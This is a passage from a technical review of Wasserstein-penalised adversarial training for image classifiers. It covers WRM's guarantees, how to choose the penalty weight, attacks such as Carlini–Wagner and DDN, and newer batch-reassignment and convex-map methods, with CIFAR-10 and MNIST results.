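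If the loss changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change, the richness term grows like √(d/n) for a model with d parameters and n training examples. For a ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, √(d/n) is about 15. Random guessing among the ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The theorem's other factors will change the exact value, but the bound is of little use for such a network. Sinha's team acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical uses.

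If the certificate is applied directly to a labelled test set, the bound has no statistical term, because the duality inequality holds for any finite set of examples. The bound then covers only those test examples.

Sinha and colleagues also prove that the achieved robustness generalises. When γ is above the threshold, the mean squared distance that the adversary moves training examples matches the mean squared distance it would move new ones, again with an error of order √(d/n). Strong concavity is essential because it makes the worst perturbation change smoothly with the model. Below the threshold, a tiny change in θ could move the worst perturbation to a different local maximum.

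### How closely the certificate followed the test loss

Sinha's team compared the certificate with the worst-case loss on test data in two experiments. The first used random points in the plane, labelled by whether they lay more than √2 from the origin, with a gap between the two classes. The network had two hidden layers, with four and two ELU units, and γ = 2 made the search strongly concave over the training data.

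They estimated the worst-case test loss at different budgets by running the penalised search on the test points with many values of γ. Each run gave the mean squared distance the points moved and their average loss after moving. If the search succeeds, duality implies that this is the worst average loss for that distance. The certificate was almost equal to the estimated worst-case test loss near ρ̂ and stayed above it at other budgets.

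About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so most of the risk came from inner points that the adversary moved outwards, and WRM pushed the boundary outwards in response. Smoothness also affected the boundary's shape. The boundary was symmetric around the origin with ELUs, which are smooth, but uneven with ReLUs, for which the search has no guarantee, and this left some directions less well protected.

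In the second experiment, on MNIST, the certificate again lay above the worst-case test loss. Both plots leave out the statistical error term, so although they show that the training surrogate predicted the test loss well, they don't show that the full theoretical bound was small. The two curves also depend on the same kind of gradient search, so both could be too low if the search missed a peak on both training and test data.

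### Statistical results from 2026

Newer work proves guarantees for both versions under different assumptions. Birrell and Shen compare the lowest worst-case loss attainable on n training examples with the lowest attainable on the whole population. The probability that one exceeds the other by more than 2Dₙ + s is at most exp(−2s²n/β²). Here the loss lies between 0 and β, and Dₙ is a richness term based on covering numbers.

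With β = 10, 50,000 examples and s = 0.1, this probability is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, so an unlucky draw of examples is a minor concern. For deep networks, the difficulty is again the size of Dₙ. A companion theorem bounds the trained model's worst-case loss on the population. Except with a small probability, this loss exceeds the best attainable by at most 4Dₙ + s plus the amount by which training missed the optimum.

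These theorems apply to average budgets with squared-distance costs, the costs that are zero up to a radius and then rise, and the hard ball. They hold for a given budget, with γ at its best value for that budget, but the proof bounds the statistical error for every γ at once. Choosing γ adds about as much complexity as two extra dimensions for a squared cost, and none for the hard ball. The bounds don't depend on the size of the budget, whereas an earlier bound that Birrell and Shen discuss grows without limit as the budget shrinks. The theorems require the loss to be bounded, and its slope with respect to the input to have one bound that holds for all models.

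Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study the penalised version with strictly convex costs such as the squared distance. They replace the network with the set of all possible classifiers, including those that output probabilities, and define the loss as one minus the probability of the correct label. They prove a central limit theorem for the lowest worst-case loss attainable on n examples. As n grows, the fluctuations of this loss around its own mean approach a normal distribution, with a spread that shrinks as 1/√n.

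That mean may differ from the population value, so Kim and Kwon prove another limit theorem, centred on the population value, for data with added random noise. Both theorems assume that a dual version of the problem has a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove this uniqueness for two classes under further conditions on the data.

These theorems don't cover the hard limit because, under it, a tiny change in the data can make the best attainable loss jump. In their example, three classes of equal size sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary may move each by at most 1 in the ℓ1 norm, which adds the absolute changes of the coordinates. All three classes can reach the origin, where the classifier can only guess and is wrong with probability 2/3. If the third point shifts outwards by any amount, it can no longer reach any point that the other two can reach. The classifier can then always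 identify the third class, and the best attainable loss falls to 1/3. Under a squared penalty, a tiny shift changes the penalty for each move only slightly, so the best attainable loss also changes only slightly. Birrell and Shen can include the hard limit because their bound on the slope of the loss excludes classifiers with such abrupt boundaries.

Kim and Kwon also bound the excess worst-case loss of the classifier learned from n examples. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/d). For MNIST, with 784 numbers per picture, halving the bound would take 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, times as many examples. If the pictures lay on a set with an effective dimension just under 10, roughly a thousand times as many would be enough. The rate is slow because the analysis allows every classifier, whereas covering-number bounds depend on the chosen class of models.

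For linear regression, much more precise results are possible. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, cover Wasserstein budgets of every order from 2 to infinity, and so both the average squared budget and the hard limit. With squared loss, radius δ and coefficients β, the two worst-case losses are

average budget:  (√(mean squared residual) + δ‖β‖_*)²

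hard limit:  mean of (|residual| + δ‖β‖_*)²,

where a residual is the difference between a prediction and the true value, and ‖β‖_* is the largest change in the prediction per unit of distance. If the residuals are 1 and 3 and δ‖β‖_* = 1, the ordinary loss is 5, the hard-limited loss is 10 and the loss under the average budget is 10.47. The adversary with the average budget moves the second example three times as far as the first.

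Stefansson and colleagues assume that the data follow a true linear rule plus noise, and study how far the fitted model's predictions are from that rule at the training inputs. With a suitable δ that shrinks as n grows, the mean squared difference falls as 1/√n for every order they cover. It falls as 1/n if the true rule uses few inputs and the data meet a further condition. A suitable δ doesn't depend on the noise level, because the minimum δ in their theorem is a ratio in which the noise scale cancels.

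These rates apply when an adversary is used to improve ordinary prediction. Protecting against an attacker of fixed strength requires keeping δ fixed, and the bound then no longer goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

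## Setting the penalty weight and the distance

All these guarantees hold for a given γ, but the user has to choose it, and a hard radius ε is much easier to choose. The radius is in the same units as the pixel values, so a limit of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels in an 8-bit image. Anyone can look at images changed by that much and judge whether they still show the same object. The penalty weight γ is an amount of loss per unit of squared distance, which nobody can judge by eye.

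Because of these units, the right γ depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every distance grows by a factor of 255, so ε must be 255 times larger and γ 65,025 times smaller for the adversary to behave as before. For MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set γ to 0.04 times the average length of a picture. On the larger scale, this rule would make γ 255 times larger, so it is only sensible for the scale they used.

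Training also changes how far a given γ lets examples move. For the linear classifier with logistic loss, weights of length 1 and γ = 1, an example that lies a distance of 1 on the wrong side of the boundary moves by 0.40, and one that lies 2 on the right side moves by 0.063. Doubling the weights doesn't change the classifier's predictions, but the first example then moves by 0.98 and the second by 0.019. The differences between neural networks can be far larger. Sinha and colleagues used the same γ to attack MNIST networks from five training methods. The mean squared distance moved differed by orders of magnitude between the networks and was smallest for the one trained with WRM.

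In practice, users try several penalty weights. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with WRM at six penalty weights and tested it against perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Penalty weight γ | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.9% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 32.6% |
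| 0.5 | 83.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.25 | 79.4% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| 0.05 | 65.0% | 43.4% |

Below 0.1, a stronger adversary lowers both accuracies. Bui's team chose a penalty weight of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for MNIST. The MNIST weight is about a seventh of the one Sinha's team had used on that dataset with a different network.

### Matching a penalty to a radius

To compare WRM with hard-limited training on equal terms, Sinha and colleagues first train a WRM model with some penalty weight γ. They run the penalised search against the finished model and measure the mean squared distance that the training examples move, which is the achieved robustness ρ̂. They then train the other methods with an ℓ2 radius of ε = √ρ̂. The radius of 0.633 for the three points with margins 2, 0 and −1 came from this rule.

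The rule equates the two adversaries in only one respect, and only at the end of training. The hard limit stays at ε throughout training, whereas the penalised adversary may have moved pictures much further or less far earlier on. The rule is also awkward to use in reverse, because a user who wants a particular ε has to guess γ, train a model, measure the distance and try again. If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum below the global one, the measured distance is not the one that the true penalised adversary would use.

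Matching across norms is even less reliable. Sinha's team compared WRM, which uses an ℓ2 penalty, with methods that use an ℓ∞ limit by setting the limit to the average ℓ∞ norm of WRM's perturbations. An ℓ2 adversary tends to concentrate its changes on a few influential pixels, which makes this norm large. For example, if it changes 25 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.2 each, the ℓ2 distance is 1, but the matched ℓ∞ adversary may change all 784 pixels by 0.2, an ℓ2 distance of 5.6.

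In one experiment, Sinha's team could not match the penalty to a fixed radius. A program learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, while a penalised adversary shifted the state that followed each push. The program's behaviour determines which states occur, so the size of the shifts changed as it learned, and a fixed radius had no clear meaning. The team could therefore compare the program only with an ordinarily trained one. With gravity five times as strong as in training, the ordinarily trained program kept the pole up for an average of 190 steps out of a possible 400, and the program trained against the adversary averaged 398.5. This suggests that a penalty can be useful even when the equivalent limit is unknown.

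### Squared or plain distance

The penalty could also be γ‖z − x‖, without the square. For the linear classifier with weights of length 1, the adversary's gain from moving an example with margin m by a distance r is then

log(1 + e^(r−m)) − γr.

The loss rises at a rate of 1/(1 + e^(m−r)), which is always below 1, and the penalty rises at the constant rate γ. If γ is at least 1, any move adds more to the penalty than to the loss, so the adversary leaves the example where it is. If γ is below 1, the loss rises faster than the penalty beyond some distance, so the adversary moves the example without limit. No value of γ makes the adversary move the example a finite, nonzero distance. The average budget of order 1 had a similar effect earlier, when the adversary moved a tiny amount of mass extremely far.

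Gradient ascent may not reveal this. At γ = 0.5, an example with margin 2 starts with a slope of only 0.12, which is less than γ, so the search doesn't move it, although any distance beyond 4 would give a net gain. An example with margin −1 starts with a slope of 0.73, so the search moves it without limit. A squared penalty's slope starts at zero and grows without limit as distance increases, so both examples move a finite distance and then stop.

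An unsquared penalty can still work if something else limits how far the adversary moves a picture. A short search does this, since ten steps of length 0.1 cannot move a picture further than 1. But the number of steps then acts as a hard limit, and the penalty mainly affects which pictures are moved that far. The pixel range also limits the distance, but two CIFAR-10 pictures can be as much as 55 apart, so this alone does not preserve what a picture shows.

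The third possibility is a loss that levels off. If the loss is the probability of the wrong label and γ = 0.1, the adversary stops 2.06 beyond the decision boundary, because moving further would add less than 0.1 to the loss per unit of distance. If the margin is above about 6.8, the penalty for moving that far exceeds the increase in loss, so the adversary does best by leaving the input unchanged.

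Attacks on finished models have the same problem. Rony and colleagues point out that cross-entropy has no upper bound, so it can dominate an unsquared penalty on the perturbation. It also starts very low when the network is confident and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size. Carlini and Wagner's attack avoids both difficulties by using the gap between the labels' raw scores, which the network computes before converting them to probabilities. This term stops changing once the wrong label leads by a chosen amount.

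### Penalties in the max norm

Squaring the max norm adds no curvature in directions that leave the largest entry unchanged. For example, raising the second entry of the perturbation (0.3, 0.1) to 0.2 increases the squared ℓ2 norm from 0.10 to 0.13 but leaves the squared max norm at 0.09.

An ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the largest change to any pixel. If that change is t, the adversary can change every other pixel by up to t without increasing the penalty. The penalised search therefore amounts to choosing t and then finding the worst point in a hard ℓ∞ ball of radius t, which is the problem that the penalty was meant to make easier.

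The clipping heuristic of Sinha and colleagues does not restore the missing curvature, but it does handle the penalty efficiently. It is a proximal method, which deals with the awkward part of an objective by solving a small problem exactly. If w is the picture after a gradient step of size η on the loss alone, the program replaces it by the z that minimises

γ‖z − x‖∞² + ‖z − w‖₂² / (2η).

The first term favours a small largest change, and the second keeps z close to w. To find the clipping level β, the program sorts the sizes of the entries of w − x from largest to smallest, v₁, v₂ and so on, and computes

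β = (v₁ + … + v_k) / (2γη + k)

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until β is at least as large as the next entry. With entries of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and 2γη = 2, k = 1 gives 0.167, which is below 0.3, and k = 2 gives 0.2, which is above 0.1. The new perturbation is (0.2, 0.2, 0.1). This formula follows from the equation in the proof by Sinha's team. The closed form in their proposition conflicts with it and would give 0.167 here.

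### Why changing a label costs infinity

Sinha and colleagues put an infinite penalty on changing a label, so for every positive γ the adversary can change only the picture. If the penalty were finite, the adversary could raise the loss greatly by changing labels alone. Under the logistic loss, flipping the label of an example with margin m raises its loss by exactly m, so the adversary would first relabel the examples that the model classifies most confidently. Training against those changes might suit a dataset with many wrong labels, but it is unrelated to perturbed pictures.

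The perturbed picture keeps its original label even when it has turned into something else. Sinha's team lowered γ until the WRM network misclassified a handwritten 8 as a 3, and the answer looked reasonable to a human. Training at such a γ would teach the network to label a 3 as an 8. A well-chosen hard radius prevents this for every picture, while a penalty prevents it only if γ is large enough for the pictures that change most easily.

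### One multiplier or many

WRM keeps one γ for all examples and all of training, which requires no extra work but lets the distances vary.

An attack on a finished model can instead search for a separate weight for each picture. Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖₂² + C × (attack term),

where C plays the role of 1/γ and the attack term falls as the wrong label gains on the right one. If C is too small, the network still answers correctly, and if it is too large, the perturbation is longer than it needs to be. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with nine trial values of C per picture and up to 10,000 steps for each. The best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536, and was often higher for adversarially trained networks. No single penalty weight would be close to the best one for all these pictures.

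Their own attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), has no penalty weight. It takes a gradient step of fixed length and then puts the picture back on a sphere around the original. The sphere's radius shrinks by 5% if the network already misclassifies the picture and grows by 5% otherwise, so it eventually oscillates around the distance at which the network's answer changes. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance of the perturbations that each attack found on ordinarily trained networks, and the time each attack took for 1,000 pictures.

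| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, nine values of C per picture | 1.396 (857 s) | 0.154 (1,793 s) | 0.469 (127,756 s) |
| Carlini–Wagner, one C, 100 steps | 1.592 (1.7 s) | 0.173 (4.6 s) | 0.986 (287 s) |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 (1.5 s) | 0.150 (4.7 s) | 0.383 (594 s) |

With one C per dataset, the penalty attack was fast but needed clearly longer perturbations, even though Rony's team had tuned C. DDN came close to the full search on MNIST and beat it on the other two datasets, but it failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet pictures.

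DDN is also fast enough to use in training. Rony's team trained on the nearest misclassified pictures that DDN found, with a hard cap on the distance. Their CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 89.0% on clean pictures and 67.6% under attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, compared with 87.3% and 56.1% for the published network of Mądry and colleagues. However, the ℓ2 test favoured DDN because Mądry's network had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations.

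DDN has to project a picture onto a sphere, which is difficult for many other measures of distance. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, keep the multiplier but adapt it while the attack runs. The attack minimises the distance subject to the condition that the network gives a wrong answer, and the multiplier μ is the weight on this condition. Let y be positive while the answer is right and negative once it is wrong. A standard version of the augmented Lagrangian method changes μ to max(0, μ + ay) for some a > 0, so the weight rises until the network errs and then falls.

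The classical method updates μ only after solving a whole minimisation problem, which is too slow for an attack of a few hundred steps. The 2020 attack updates μ at every step. This made μ fluctuate, so the attack keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the proposed one. With μ = 1, a = 2 and y = 0.3, the proposed weight is 1.6 and the smoothed one is 1.06. On one MNIST digit, smoothing reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. Because it needs only gradients, the attack also works with CIEDE2000, a measure of visible colour difference, and with LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two pictures.

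### Adjusting the multiplier to a budget

During training, a separate search for every picture would have to start again whenever θ changed. A cheaper option is to state a budget ρ for the mean squared distance and let the program adjust one shared γ. By the envelope formula, the slope of γρ + mean surrogate with respect to γ is ρ minus the mean squared distance moved. A gradient step on γ is therefore

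γ ← γ − s × (ρ − mean squared distance),

with a step size s and a floor at zero. If the budget is 0.25, the adversary moves the current batch by a mean squared distance of 0.40 and s is 0.1, γ rises by 0.015. If the adversary stays within the budget, γ falls. Robey and colleagues adjust their weight on the clean loss in the same way.

The user now chooses a distance, which is much easier to interpret than γ, and the update uses only distances the search has already computed. But the budget limits only the average distance, and γ may fall below the value needed for the search objective to have a single peak.

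### A ball with a soft edge

Bui and colleagues combine an adjustable multiplier with a radius. If c is the distance between the changed picture and the original, their cost is

c  if c < ε,  and  ε + (c − ε)/τ  if c ≥ ε.

τ controls how steeply the cost rises outside the ball. The CIFAR-10 experiments use ε = 8/255 and τ = 4/255, so the cost is 0.031 at a distance of 8/255 and 0.281, about nine times as high, at 9/255. As τ shrinks, the cost approaches a hard limit at radius ε. Unlike the costs of Birrell and Shen, which are zero up to the radius, this one is also positive for any movement inside the ball.

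The training objective is

minimise over θ and γ ≥ 0:  γε + average of max { g(x′) − γ × cost(x′, x) }.

In the soft version of PGD training, g is the clean loss plus β times the loss on the changed picture x′. In the soft version of TRADES, β multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. The paper also covers MART, a variant of TRADES that gives more weight to pictures on which the network is less confident.

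Bui's team prove that the usual hard-limited methods are special cases in which the penalty is infinite outside the ball. The penalty for movement inside the ball doesn't affect this result, because it is at most γε, which the first term of the objective is large enough to offset, and both vanish as γ approaches zero.

The algorithm differs from PGD training in two of its steps:

1. Start each picture at a random point in the ball. At every search step, move each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises g, then pull the picture back towards the original by an amount proportional to γ, and more strongly outside the ball. There is no projection, and only the pixel range is a hard limit.

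2. Lower γ if the average cost over the batch is below ε, and raise it if the cost is above.

3. Adjust θ on the changed pictures as usual.

The search separates the push from the pull because the gradient of the distance term can be much larger than that of the loss (600 times as large on MNIST) and would otherwise hold the pictures at their starting points. On CIFAR-10, the pull uses the ℓ2 distance so that it acts on every changed pixel, but the update of γ still uses the max norm. The program therefore solves the stated objective only approximately.

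In a small two-dimensional experiment, one class formed a cluster with 10% of the points, and the other formed two clusters, one near the first class and one far away. During training with ε = 1, the soft edge let points near the boundary move further than 1, while those in the distant cluster stayed close to where they began. The learned boundary moved towards the small cluster, which reduced protection there but increased it elsewhere. Under an attack of radius 2, accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary PGD training.

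The gains were smaller on photographs. Each pair in the table lists the figure for the hard limit first and the figure for the distance penalty second.

| Dataset and network | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 86.4% → 86.4% | 42.5% → 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 80.8% → 84.4% | 49.1% → 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | 72.4% → 73.5% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
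| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 68.1% → 69.6% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | PGD | 84.93% → 84.60% | 52.12% → 52.98% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 85.70% → 84.93% | 53.82% → 54.45% |

The limit was 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet-18, AutoAttack ran on 1,000 test images, which leaves a sampling error of about 1.6 points in each robust accuracy, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. For the wide networks, it ran on the full test set, and the distance penalty added less than one point of robust accuracy while slightly lowering clean accuracy.

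The most striking results are for MNIST attacks that exceed the training radius of 0.3. At a radius of 0.375, the soft edge raised accuracy from 6.8% to 79.2% for PGD training and from 5.8% to 95.1% for TRADES. Bui's team measured these figures only with PGD attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them considerably.

The soft edge allows larger perturbations, but their size accounts for only a small part of the gain in accuracy. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the average max norm was 0.034 instead of 0.031, and 78% of pixels had moved slightly beyond the hard limit. To test whether this explained the gain, Bui and colleagues trained an ordinary PGD network with a radius of 0.034. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 46.7%, compared with 46.0% for the original radius and 48.9% for the soft edge. A radius of 0.037 gave 44.9%.

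The cause of the rest is less clear. The paper credits the adjustable multiplier, which links the pictures in a batch through their average cost, but also reports that the multiplier falls to zero during training and stays there. A zero multiplier removes the distance penalty, so ten steps of 2/255 from a random start could move a pixel as far as 28/255, yet no pixel in the paper's measurements moved more than 1.1 times the radius. An average max norm of 0.034 should also have produced a cost of about 0.2, six times the budget, and raised the multiplier. The paper does not explain how these observations fit together.

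## Penalised training against a strong adversary

The guarantees for WRM require γ to exceed L/2, which also limits how much the adversary can raise the loss. If the loss rises by at most G per unit of distance, moving a picture by r gains the adversary at most Gr − γr² after the penalty, and this never exceeds G²/(4γ). With γ above L/2, the surrogate is therefore less than G²/(2L) above the ordinary loss. For G = 1 and L = 1,000, the difference is below 0.0005, so minimising the surrogate is almost the same as ordinary training.

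Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues raise this objection against WRM. The CIFAR-10 results from Bui's team are consistent with it, as robust accuracy more than tripled when γ fell from 5 to 0.1. The objection is weaker for small, smooth networks, such as the MNIST network that Sinha's team used, where a moderate γ gave strong concavity at nearly all training digits.

When γ is small enough to allow a strong adversary, the penalised loss can have many peaks, and gradient ascent climbs whichever peak is uphill from the original picture. Abdollahpoorrostam's team propose two remedies, both of which use information from other pictures to try to reach better peaks.

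### Two points that should swap destinations

For a fixed model, let T(x) be the point to which the adversary moves x. The adversary wants to maximise the average over the examples of

loss(T(xᵢ)) − γ‖T(xᵢ) − xᵢ‖².

For examples with the same label, these searches differ only in the point xᵢ from which the penalty measures distance, so a good destination for one example may also be good for another.

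Suppose the search sends x₁ to z₁ and x₂ to z₂. If the two examples swap destinations, the sum of their losses stays the same, but the total squared distance may fall. If it does, the original destinations were not the best ones. The best destinations must therefore satisfy

(z₁ − z₂) · (x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0,

which says that the two points keep roughly the same orientation to each other when they move. The same argument applies to three or more examples that pass their destinations round in a circle. A map that no such exchange can make cheaper is cyclically monotone.

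Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example in the plane where plain gradient ascent breaks this rule. The loss has two long, narrow hills running from left to right, one of height 200 centred at (6, 2) and the other of height 500 centred at (−6, −2). The data points are x₁ = (−1, 1) and x₂ = (1, −1), and γ is 3. Each point starts on the flank of the hill that is closer vertically, although the top of that hill is further away horizontally. After 8,000 small steps, x₁ has reached z₁ = (2.17, 1.98) on the low hill, and x₂ has reached z₂ = (−3.96, −2.00) on the high one. The points have crossed horizontally, and the product in the condition is about −4.3.

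| Destinations | Loss minus penalty, x₁ | Loss minus penalty, x₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to z₁, x₂ to z₂ (plain ascent) | 125.9 | 391.7 | 258.8 |
| x₁ to z₂, x₂ to z₁ (swapped) | 415.2 | 128.2 | 271.7 |
| both to z₂ | 415.2 | 391.7 | 403.5 |

The Monge gap measures the waste as the mean squared distance moved minus the smallest mean squared distance that would take the same starting points to the same set of destinations. In the example, plain ascent moves the points a mean squared distance of 18.3 when 14.0 would have been enough, so the gap is 4.3. Abdollahpoorrostam's team prove that the adversary's average falls short of its maximum by at least γ times the Monge gap. Here γ is 3, so the bound is 3 × 4.3 = 12.9, which is exactly the gain from the swap.

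However, sending both points to the high hill gains 144.7, more than ten times as much. Most of plain ascent's loss here comes from x₁ climbing the wrong hill, and only a small part comes from wasted distance. A Monge gap of zero also does not show that an adversary is strong, because an adversary that leaves every picture unchanged has a gap of zero.

If its steps are small enough, plain ascent can make points cross only in two or more dimensions. When two points meet on a line, the loss pushes both equally, and each one's penalty pulls it back towards the side it started on.

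### Sharing candidates across a batch

The first remedy is multi-start particle ascent (MPA). For each batch of training examples, the program

1. puts the original examples into a pool of candidate destinations;

2. lets every example choose the candidate with the highest loss minus penalty, measured from its own starting point;

3. improves each chosen candidate by several steps of gradient ascent;

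4. puts the improved candidates into a new pool, and repeats the choice and the ascent for a few rounds;

5. lets every example choose once more, then updates the model on the chosen points.

Several examples may be assigned the same candidate, which a simple swap would not allow. In the example with two hills, x₁ starts with a loss of 34.3. At x₂ it would have a loss of 85.5 and a penalty of 24, and this net value of 61.5 is higher, so it moves there before any ascent. Both points then climb the high hill. After the last assignment, no example would have a higher net value at another's destination, so the map is cyclically monotone on the batch.

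Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that MPA stops changing after finitely many rounds if each round of ascent runs until it converges. This requires the gradient of the loss to change at a bounded rate and the loss to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with sigmoid or softplus units can meet these conditions, but networks with ReLUs, such as the usual ResNet-18, do not.

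The second theorem shows that for every γ > 0, MPA comes within any chosen tolerance of the adversary's true maximum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. It doesn't require strong concavity, but it again assumes a smooth loss, and also that the examples are drawn independently from a distribution with positive density everywhere. In a large enough batch, almost every best destination will then have an example close to it, and the first round of choices will find that example, so the proof hardly needs gradient ascent.

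In high dimensions, the theorem requires enormous batches, while the experiments used batches of 256. Even for a standard normal distribution, the required batch size grows as the tolerance to the power −m/2, where m is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 picture, m is 3,072, so halving the tolerance multiplies the required batch size by 2¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁴⁶².

With an ordinary batch, MPA can do worse than plain ascent, because an early jump to another example may lead away from a higher peak nearby. Running ascent before the first choice would prevent this, but the second theorem would no longer apply. Abdollahpoorrostam's team tried both orders and found that jumping first came closer to the maximum.

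### One convex function for all the perturbations

The second remedy replaces the separate searches with a single neural network that moves any picture it receives. By a classical theorem, a map T is cyclically monotone exactly when it follows the slopes of a convex function ψ. If ψ is differentiable, then T(x) = ∇ψ(x). For example, the function ½‖x‖² has gradient x, so its map leaves every picture unchanged. By Brenier's theorem, a closely related result, the map that turns one continuous distribution into another with the smallest average squared distance is also the gradient of a convex function.

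To keep ψ convex, Abdollahpoorrostam's team use an input-convex neural network. Its units are convex and increasing, and the weights between its hidden layers are exponentials of free parameters, so they are always positive. Adding convex functions with positive weights, or applying a convex increasing function to a convex one, gives another convex function. The output also includes a quadratic term, ½xᵀ(D + AᵀA)x, where D is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries and A has a chosen number of rows. Training starts with T close to the identity. For each batch, the program takes 20 gradient steps to improve the map, then updates the classifier on the moved pictures.

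This guarantees a Monge gap of zero and gives a map that also works on new pictures. The adversary may still be weak, because the best map the chosen network can represent may be poor and gradient ascent may not find it.

Labels cause a further difficulty, because the swap argument requires the sum of the losses to stay the same, and this can fail when the labels differ. Suppose a cat lies at −0.1 on a line and a dog at 0.1, and the classifier calls everything left of zero a cat. The adversary raises the loss by moving the cat to the right and the dog to the left, so at a low enough penalty the best destinations cross. A cyclically monotone map that takes only the picture as input cannot produce this crossing. The parameter counts in the paper match a network that takes the 3,072 pixel values and no label. Using a separate convex function for each class would avoid the restriction.

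The quadratic term also seems to make up most of the map. With one or two rows in A, the hidden layers contributed less than a tenth as much as AᵀAx, a linear function of the picture. With the smallest hidden layers, increasing the number of rows from 32 to 512 raised accuracy under PGD from 52.4% to 58.1%. Keeping 32 rows and using much larger hidden layers raised it nearly as much, to 57.4%, but took 6,813 s instead of 4,037 s.

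### Smoothing the search with entropy

Sinkhorn methods, which go back to *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), avoid the choice of a single peak. They add an entropy term to the transport cost, which rewards the adversary for spreading each example over many destinations. The worst distribution for an example at x then has a density proportional to

exp([loss(z) − γ‖z − x‖²] / κ),

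where κ sets the amount of smoothing. As κ approaches zero, the mass gathers at the highest peaks. With a larger κ, lower peaks also receive some of it, so a near and a far maximum of equal height both count.

Training then has to draw samples from this distribution. Langevin sampling is one way to do this. It adds random noise to each step of gradient ascent so that a point can leave a low peak. Sampling slows training, and too few samples make the gradients unreliable. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, points out that the analyses of many such methods assume a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded. Wang instead searches for the worst distribution directly while training the model.

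For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports roughly the same clean accuracy as ordinary training and higher accuracy under one-step and PGD attacks. Linear models on raw pixels differ greatly from deep networks, where the samples have far more peaks to cover.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison

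Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 200 passes through the data, then for 50 more with each method. The penalised methods used γ = 30, and the hard limit was an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, matching the test attacks. WFR (Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao) is another entropy-based method that moves a cloud of interacting points for each image.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Runtime |
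|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | – |
| Plain penalised ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| Hard ball | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00% | 53.12% | 49.61% | 6,241 s |
| WFR | 91.03% | 53.28% | 50.37% | 6,396 s |
| Unrestricted network map | 89.46% | 50.34% | 44.27% | 11,051 s |
| Batch reassignment (MPA) | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
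| Convex-network map | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

Plain penalised ascent and the hard ball gave nearly the same results. The two new methods improved both clean and robust accuracy, but took five to six times as long to run as the hard ball. Lowering γ in stages from 60 to 30 raised the convex-network map's accuracy under AutoAttack to 58.92%.

The new methods also did better than the other robust ones on corrupted pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones. Average accuracy was 83.2% for MPA, 82.8% for the convex-network map, 81.9% for ordinary training and 79.9% for training with the hard ball. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, ordinary training was still clearly ahead, with 87.1% against 82.6% for the convex-network map.

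Exchanging destinations is unlikely to have caused MPA's gain on photographs. At γ = 30, the adversary moves a photograph by r only if this raises the loss by at least 30r². If the loss can rise by at most 10, no photograph moves further than 0.58, so one can use another's destination only if the two originals lie within 1.16 of each other. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 is a typical difference of about five shades out of 255 in each colour of each pixel, so the two would have to be near-duplicates. A random batch of 256 photographs will rarely contain such a pair.

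Without exchanges, MPA is plain ascent with different settings. MPA used 30 search steps per picture and fixed step sizes, while plain ascent used 20 steps and adaptive step sizes. A run with MPA's settings and no exchanges would show whether the exchanges or the settings explain the difference in results, but the comparison does not include one.

The published settings also do not show how far MPA's search moved the images. The step sizes were 0.1 and then 0.05. Where the loss is flat, a step of size η multiplies the displacement by 1 − 2γη, which is −5 for η = 0.1, so each step would overshoot more than the last. Dividing the gradients by the batch size would make the search stable but slow. The paper says its adaptive step rule uses the batch average, but not whether MPA's fixed steps do too.

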